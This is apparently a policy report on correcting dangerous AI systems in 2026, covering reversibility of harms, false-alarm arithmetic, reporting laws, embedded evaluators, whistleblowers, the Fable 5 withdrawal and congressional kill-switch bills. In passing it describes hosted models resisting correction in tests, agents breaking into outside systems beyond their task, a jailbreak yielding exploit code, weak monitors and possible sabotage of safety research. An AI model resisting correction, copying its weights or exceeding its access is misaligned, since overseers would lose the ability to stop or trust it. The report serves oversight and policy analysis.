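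A developer can still switch off a hosted model that resists correction, because staff can stop the computers without the model's help. Resistance matters more when people rely on the AI to carry out its own correction, or have put AI in charge of monitoring other AI. It would be a much harder problem if a model could copy its weights to machines its developer doesn't control, because the developer couldn't switch off those copies, just as it can't switch off other people's copies of a published model.

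### Ranking the obstacles

The table lists the obstacles from hardest to easiest to reverse, as of late 2026. The order is a judgment and would change if AI systems could copy themselves or if most hospitals and governments came to depend on them.

| Obstacle | How fast it sets in | What reversal would take | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Probably minutes after release | Deleting every copy in the world | Practically irreversible |
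| Published methods | On publication | Stopping all use until skills fade, which may take decades | Practically irreversible, though using a method still takes chips |
| Stolen weights | As soon as the thief has a copy | Finding the thief and every duplicate | Rarely reversible |
| Distilled abilities | Weeks, if the claim about Kimi K3 is right | Withdrawing every student model | Reversible only while the students are hosted |
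| Competition | Already present | Rules that bind all serious competitors, with verification | Reversible, but not by one company |
| Dependence on AI in general | Months to years | Rebuilding ways to work without it | Reversible at a high and rising cost |
| Financial stakes | Months to years | A government order, or investors who accept losses | Reversible, with delay |
| Dependence on one hosted model | Weeks to months | Moving to another model | Usually reversible within weeks or months |
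| Resistance by a hosted AI | Already visible in tests | Shutdown from outside, without the agent's help | Reversible while the developer controls every copy |

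## Early warning: thresholds, reports and outside assessors

Most of the obstacles to correction grow with time, so earlier warning makes them easier to overcome. A warning system needs an indicator that changes before the harm is done and a threshold at which that change counts as an alarm. The alarm then has to reach someone independent of the project, and that person or the company has to be required to respond.

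OpenAI had an indicator and a trigger two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the alert went to on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the test.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 in 100 AI projects is dangerous. An alarm catches 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 projects:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
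| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. In general, if a share p of projects is dangerous, and the alarm catches a share s of those and flags a share f of the safe ones, the chance that an alarm is real is:

sp ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)]

A government that shut down every flagged project would close 5.5 safe ones for each dangerous one, and companies would soon stop cooperating. Ignoring the alarm would also be a mistake, because a flagged project has a 15% chance of being dangerous, up from 1% before the alarm. A response that always works is worth making if the harm it would prevent in a dangerous project is more than 6.5 times the harm the response causes. Holding back a model for two weeks easily meets that condition if the danger is a catastrophe, but dismantling a company might not.

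This supports responding in stages. The first alarm could trigger a minor, reversible step, such as a short hold on wider use while a separate team runs another test. In the example, the hold would delay about 6% of projects. If the second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 81 of the 90 dangerous projects and about 25 of the 495 safe ones. Of the projects flagged by both tests, 77% are dangerous, which justifies a much more disruptive response.

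Out of every 100 dangerous projects, the second test clears nine that the first one caught, so the two together miss 19. If the second test takes two months and the danger doubles every 3.6 months, the danger also grows by almost half during the test, unless the project is put on hold at the first alarm.

The two tests' errors may not be independent. If half of the first test's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, only 24% of the projects flagged by both are dangerous. Agreement between two teams is therefore weaker evidence when they use the same benchmark, or the same AI model to read transcripts.

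Nobody knows the true share of dangerous projects. If it were 1 in 10, two thirds of first alarms would be real. If dangerous projects become more common as models become more capable, an alarm that officials could reasonably doubt in 2024 may deserve much more trust later, even if the test has not improved.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

In their policies, leading AI companies name dangerous levels of ability and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

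OpenAI had already said that Astra might reach this level, and confirmed it after running more tests. This was roughly a staged response, and the public heard about both steps. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if the company observes or expects a dramatic speed-up. When Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on its expectations and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

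A trigger based on what a company expects can go off earlier than one based on what it has observed, which helps when progress is fast. Clearly observing a speed-up may take months of data, and by then the research will have advanced further. But outsiders can't check what executives expect, whereas they can, at least in principle, check an observation. A less cautious company can therefore delay the trigger by forecasting a slightly smaller speed-up.

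Thresholds also go out of date when the tests behind them become too easy. In its predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. That judgment may well have been right, but a test can't show that a model is still below a threshold without setting an upper limit on its ability.

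### Measuring the speed of research

Testers who look for particular abilities have to guess which ones will be dangerous. Measuring the pace of research avoids that guess, because faster research makes all dangerous abilities arrive sooner, including those nobody has thought to test for.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three indicators for tracking the speed of AI development from outside. The Japanese news site article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its own measurements, which outside evaluators were supposed to verify. They included figures of 26% for research led by AI and zero for fully autonomous work.

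These numbers could serve as an alarm only if somebody chose a trigger in advance and decided how to handle uncertainty. METR's main measurement of Anthropic's speed-up had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under a rule to act at 2, a company with that result can argue for months about whether it has reached the threshold. A better rule would start easy measures when the upper end of the interval passes 2 and more demanding ones when the lower end does. By METR's numbers, Anthropic would already have started the easy measures.

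Wording also matters when a measurement is close to a threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" in Anthropic's August risk report.

### What the law makes companies report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets the legal duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet them. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

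| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the urgent cases |
| SB 53, internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company proposes | The same office |
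| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | New York State |
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after reaching that amount, or after learning that it will | The European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

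The deadlines for reporting incidents all start when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in, and the Australian government learned of it on day 84. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the government by day 69, and a 72-hour deadline by day 57, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered that break-in anyway. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent taking non-public statistics from a government website fits neither description, as far as anyone knows. The law's high threshold reduces false alarms, but many of the incidents of 2026 would have been useful warnings because they did so little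 harm.

California's rule on internal use is unusual because it requires companies to report before anything goes wrong. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. But the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment, which won't include dangers the company has missed. The reports are quarterly, so the state's information can be three months out of date, and in that time something that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1.8-fold.

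The EU's notification rule can give warning even earlier, since a company usually knows before a training run ends how much compute it will use. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A company that intends to keep a model for its own researchers in California may not have to notify the EU.

Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, matching a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP would take only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, which is well below California's threshold and barely above the EU's. Lowering the thresholds to compensate would burden more small developers.

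The public will learn little from these reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. The state will publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports once a year, starting in 2027, but the law does not provide for one on internal use. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report on a dangerous flaw could help someone exploit it. The penalties are a bigger weakness, because California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI spent every two days searching its old records.

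### A government's look before release

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The government can then test the models itself instead of relying on company summaries.

Thirty days before release is late for officials to get their first look at a model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before announcing it, so under this arrangement officials would first have seen it after about six months. A company need not show the government a model it never releases. Testing under the framework could still reveal a dangerous ability before millions of customers get access to it.

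It is unclear how voluntary the framework is. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis for the legal site Lawfare, describes it as a licensing system in practice. If so, companies have a strong reason to take part. Outsiders know little about what the government tests or how it decides, and *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Officials could receive a warning under this system without anyone else learning about it or finding out whether they acted on it.

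### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor can find things the company has missed and inform people the company hasn't told. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can learn that by questioning the model.

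Companies say they can't publish all the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company would rather show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It compares this to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks.

METR had tried a version of this earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies approved which non-public facts the public report could disclose. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model. A fixed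 schedule is useful because a company can't avoid an assessment by not releasing its models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a later review of Anthropic's August report for METR, shows how much private evidence can change an assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low but, as 春夏冬 recounts, they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk if there had been one.

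The private version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitors had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitors were weaker than public information suggested, and that some kinds of sabotage of safety research were more likely. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items, test its monitoring from end to end, and add to its list of risks the possibility that AI corrupts the company's own safety decisions.

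In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to give embedded assessors employee-like access. Six METR staff began work at Anthropic in October. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce details its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

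| Assessor | Access | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with tools and systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk team | No customer data or legally privileged material, and normally no details of model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can redact set categories of information and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI must approve in advance which employees they can talk to freely | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
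| METR at OpenAI | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first assessment covers only that run | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
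| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Focused on monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic's arrangement gives the assessors much broader access than Transluce has. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It will see at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones, so the public will learn nothing from Transluce about unreleased models, which the public knows least about. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is better placed than the public to demand a response, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

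Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. This unusual restriction protects OpenAI against rumours, and it also lets the company respond before the public hears what its engineers have said.

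NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. One of its managers said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

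Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but thinks it has fallen short of Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he seems right. Still, an assessor with narrow access to the largest reinforcement-learning run might find something important months before the model reached customers.

Outside assessors can't always tell the public quickly what they find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it. But if assessors find evidence that a model deceives its developers, a delay mostly lengthens the time before anyone outside the company can act.

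Redactions make a finding harder to check, even when it comes out promptly. METR could say what kinds of evidence Anthropic had redacted from its November assessment, but readers couldn't check the conclusions. On 27 November the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

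### Goodwill, money and secrets

METR works at Anthropic by invitation, without the legal authority that bank examiners have. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its only authority comes from Anthropic, which can withdraw it, and it isn't independent. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

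The objection about authority is hard to answer without a law. METR's record partly answers the one about independence. Its staff have published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic's monitors and estimates of research speed, even when Anthropic could have vetoed the text. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its wording in ways outsiders wouldn't notice, and Anthropic's tolerance for criticism hasn't yet been tested by a finding that would force it to give up a major model.

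Payment creates a similar problem. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, while Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. 春夏冬 notes that neither kind of fund exists yet. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

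Together, Anthropic and Accenture would spend at least $400 million a year on average. That is in the same range as what it costs to build a leading system from scratch, so the largest companies can afford it. Small developers couldn't, and requiring this much of everyone would leave frontier development to a few rich firms. Scaling the requirement to a company's compute or revenue, as California does, avoids most of the problem.

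Companies also worry that assessors will leak their secrets. An embedded team of six adds little to the risk at a company with thousands of employees, but METR's staff now work inside two competing companies. Anthropic therefore isolates the embedded team from the rest of METR. It also normally withholds details of model architecture, because it thinks they are rarely relevant to risk and would be especially damaging if leaked. Outside attackers could also steal secrets from an assessor. In its *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

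An assessor that holds the secrets of several AI companies will be an attractive target for spies. This risk is a good reason to have assessors work on the companies' own machines, as OpenAI does. It does little to justify keeping assessors out, since the companies already hold the same secrets and more.

### Employees who raise the alarm

An employee may notice things no indicator measures and can raise an alarm before any test, report or visit is due, but doing so could put their career at risk.

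SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

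California's SB 53 may not protect an ordinary engineer who happens to discover a problem. The state's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal. SB 53 also does not list journalists or outside assessors among the people an employee can safely tell.

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI showed why that last omission could matter. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but was no more specific.

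The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He was the technical contact for outside evaluators and said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni, who was working with other companies to ensure AI can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

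Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation, and a person can sincerely believe that a disclosure served safety and still have broken a reasonable rule. Either way, other employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an assessor are safe, so the cautious choice is to say less. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

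OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a list of what staff may tell assessors, and it could do so without conceding anything about the case. A law could also add approved assessors to the people employees can tell without risking their jobs.

### Who still does not know

The table shows when each audience would hear of a danger, if the instrument works as intended.

| Instrument | Developer | Its government | Public | Rival state |
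|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | When its own tests show the danger | When the company announces it | When the company announces it | With the public |
| Measures of research speed | As soon as it measures | When the company publishes | When the company publishes | With the public |
| Incident reports | Already knows | Usually days after the developer finds out | In California, in an anonymised yearly summary | With the public, if at all |
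| Internal-use reports | Already knows | Up to three months later | SB 53 does not require publication | With the public, if at all |
| Voluntary pre-release access | If the government shares its results | Up to 30 days before release | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Embedded assessors | During the assessment | When the assessor publishes, unless told earlier | Weeks or months later, with redactions | With the public |
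| Whistleblowers | When someone speaks up internally | When someone contacts officials | When someone contacts the press | With the public |

Developers gain most from outside assessors and from employees who disagree with their managers, because most other early warning methods reflect what the company already believes.

The developer's own government is better informed than it was in 2025, but unevenly. California receives summaries about internal use, while the federal government sees models shortly before release. An official who wanted to follow one dangerous project from training to internal use would have to combine partial information from several agencies. Other countries' governments would often have to rely on newspaper reports, as the British committee found.

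Of all the audiences for these measures, rival states get the least information they can trust. If an American company announces that it has not crossed a threshold, officials in Beijing have no way to check, and they may suspect it has a reason to understate its progress. If it announces that it has crossed one, they may speed up their own programme. None of these measures would help anyone find a covert project, since its backers would not set public thresholds, file reports or invite METR to assess it.

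Even when a warning reaches the right people, they may not be required to do much about it. SB 53 comes closest to requiring action, because it makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company that promises to hold back a model above some threshold, and then releases it anyway, can be fined. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

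## Pauses, withdrawals and shutdowns after a warning

Someone who knows of a danger still needs a way to stop it. The mildest measures need only a developer's cooperation and can work within hours, while the most drastic would probably need new laws or a treaty. The table shows the situation in the United States in December 2026. The times for the last two measures are rough estimates, since no government has tried either on a large AI company.

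| Measure | Who can impose it | How long it takes | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a model to approved users | The developer, sometimes at the government's request | Hours to days | Use by the developer's own staff; misuse by approved users |
| Withdrawing a hosted model | The developer; the Commerce Department has forced it once, on disputed legal grounds | Hours | Weights on the developer's machines; other models trained on its answers |
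| Halting a training run | The developer; no federal law expressly lets a regulator order it | Minutes after the decision | Weights saved earlier in the run; training elsewhere |
| Capping the pace of development | Each developer for itself; a draft bill would let a federal agency do it | At least 18 months after that bill became law | Developers in other countries |
| Powering down data centres | The owner; a government would probably need emergency powers | Hours at a known site | Hidden sites; copies of the weights |
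| Dismantling chips | The owner; a treaty could require it | Months to years for a large stock | Published methods; small hidden clusters |

Developers can halt a training run in response to an uncertain alarm without losing much. They save copies of the weights as they go, so they can resume from the last copy, and they can use the chips for other work in the meantime. But the saved weights remain after a halt, and developers have to find every version of them. OpenAI at first missed one version after the Hugging Face attack.

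Cutting the power stops everything in a building, including services unrelated to the danger. A government could probably reach more chips by giving orders to their owners than by searching for the buildings that house them, since analysts know who owns most frontier AI chips but not where most of them are. Dismantling the world's 20.2 million such chips would be slower still, taking five and a half years at 10,000 a day.

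### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The American government has once forced a company to withdraw a leading model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that were using it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

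The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, so withdrawing a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people took about seven hours at most. Customers could still use the company's older models.

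The letter did not explain the government's security concern. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. When it tested older and weaker models, many could find the same flaws, and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the order took away an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and outsiders have mostly heard its side because the letter gave no details.

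The models became available again in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

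Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for government tests. It isn't clear which of these steps changed officials' minds. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that nobody had immediately explained what led to the decision.

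The case is good evidence that people can correct a hosted model quickly, even when it has many customers. The order came three days after release, and Anthropic took an evening to comply. But the conditions were favourable, since Anthropic obeyed at once, customers could switch to other models, and the model did not resist. A company with more to lose might have gone to court first.

Anthropic still had the models' weights after the order, and the order's terms, as Anthropic described them, did not bar its American staff from using the models. The government also could not take back answers that people had already collected, such as any that Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K3.

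Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. People can copy encryption programs, and they can copy a model's weights once those are published, so export controls would do almost nothing about a published model. The controls worked so quickly on Fable 5 because its users never had its weights.

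### Doubts about the order

American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers it a stretch to apply this to a hosted model, because a user has only potential access to answers that do not exist yet. The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the model on its list of controlled items instead. But the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

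Many people also doubted the government's motives. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is challenging in court. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the June order targeted Anthropic or reflected an extreme concern for national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

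Girnus thought Anthropic had brought this on itself, because it had said its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely and could hardly complain when a government believed it. This argument has some merit. Officials who hear a company call a model dangerous, and then hear that someone has bypassed its safeguards, have a reason to act before they have all the facts. If the bypass had been as serious as they feared, waiting a week for evidence could have been very harmful.

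No one can check either side's account of the motives without knowing the government's reasons. This is also a problem for future emergencies, because companies and the public will be slower to accept an order if they suspect that the last one was a punishment. A month before the order, Turner Loesel objected in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that a regulatory choke point over AI would become a political tool.

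Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. One simple safeguard would be for emergency orders to lapse after 14 days unless officials showed a court their evidence. The government could still have acted on 12 June, but would have had to justify itself by 26 June to keep the order in force. The court could hear the evidence in private if publishing it would help attackers.

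After the order, the government took the milder step of asking OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats this request as further evidence that the government's voluntary framework amounts to compulsory licensing.

### Powers before Congress

Three major proposals in Congress would replace this improvisation with a permanent system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

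| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Mainly controls release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards before internal or external use; limits on the pace of development | Most measures start after 18 months |

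The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing unseen development, because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally, even if the company never releases it. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

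The Commerce Secretary would get that emergency authority almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for five doublings at METR's latest rate. If the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would be able to stop a model during those months but would have no inspectors to judge whether it needed stopping. Officials were in much the same position in June, when they acted on an outside report about a model that was already public. Sending in the evaluators first would make the emergency power safer and more useful.

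Congresswoman Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in July. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that this version's emergency power would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model even inside the company, so it could have covered unreleased models. Companies would also have had 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, which Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines to include any loss of control or theft of model weights. California's law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so federal officials could have learned of many more near misses under the July bill.

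An order to stop a model is useful only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. A duty to rehearse shutdowns might have helped OpenAI find the version it missed that week.

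None of these bills is law. Senators told reporters in September that AI legislation was making no progress, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new proposals are more detailed than most earlier ones, but any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse when the next Congress meets, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even after a bill passes, an agency has to write detailed rules and defend them in court.

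AI companies will also try to influence what passes. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The dispute shows how hard it is to write a good emergency power. A company that has just lost its best model for 18 days wants a high standard of evidence, but too high a standard would prevent officials from acting until the danger was obvious.

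### Capping the pace

Some people would rather slow development than wait to stop it in an emergency. The AI Futures Project proposed ways to pace AI within the United States in August 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them.

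A limit on capabilities targets the actual danger but is hard to enforce. Estimates of a model's time horizon can be so imprecise that a company accused of exceeding a limit of 20 hours could plausibly deny it. A limit on compute is much easier to check, but it doesn't account for better algorithms. Suppose that every year the regulator lets developers double their training compute, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given result by two thirds. Models would then improve as though training compute were growing sixfold a year.

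CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule would apply to the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and inspectors could check compliance by asking who reviewed a sample of changes to a model's code. But "meaningful" would need a careful definition, because a person who approves a thousand changes a day can't review each one properly.

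Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit depends on a regulator being able to see how far a firm has gone and hold it there. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could supply some of that knowledge about American companies, but they could do nothing about foreign ones. A strict American limit would gradually become less useful as foreign companies caught up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

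Six months could be enough to fix a particular fault or finish a set of tests, but Gan's regulator needed at least 17 months of safety research, even when the company devoted all its compute to it.

### A treaty to stop

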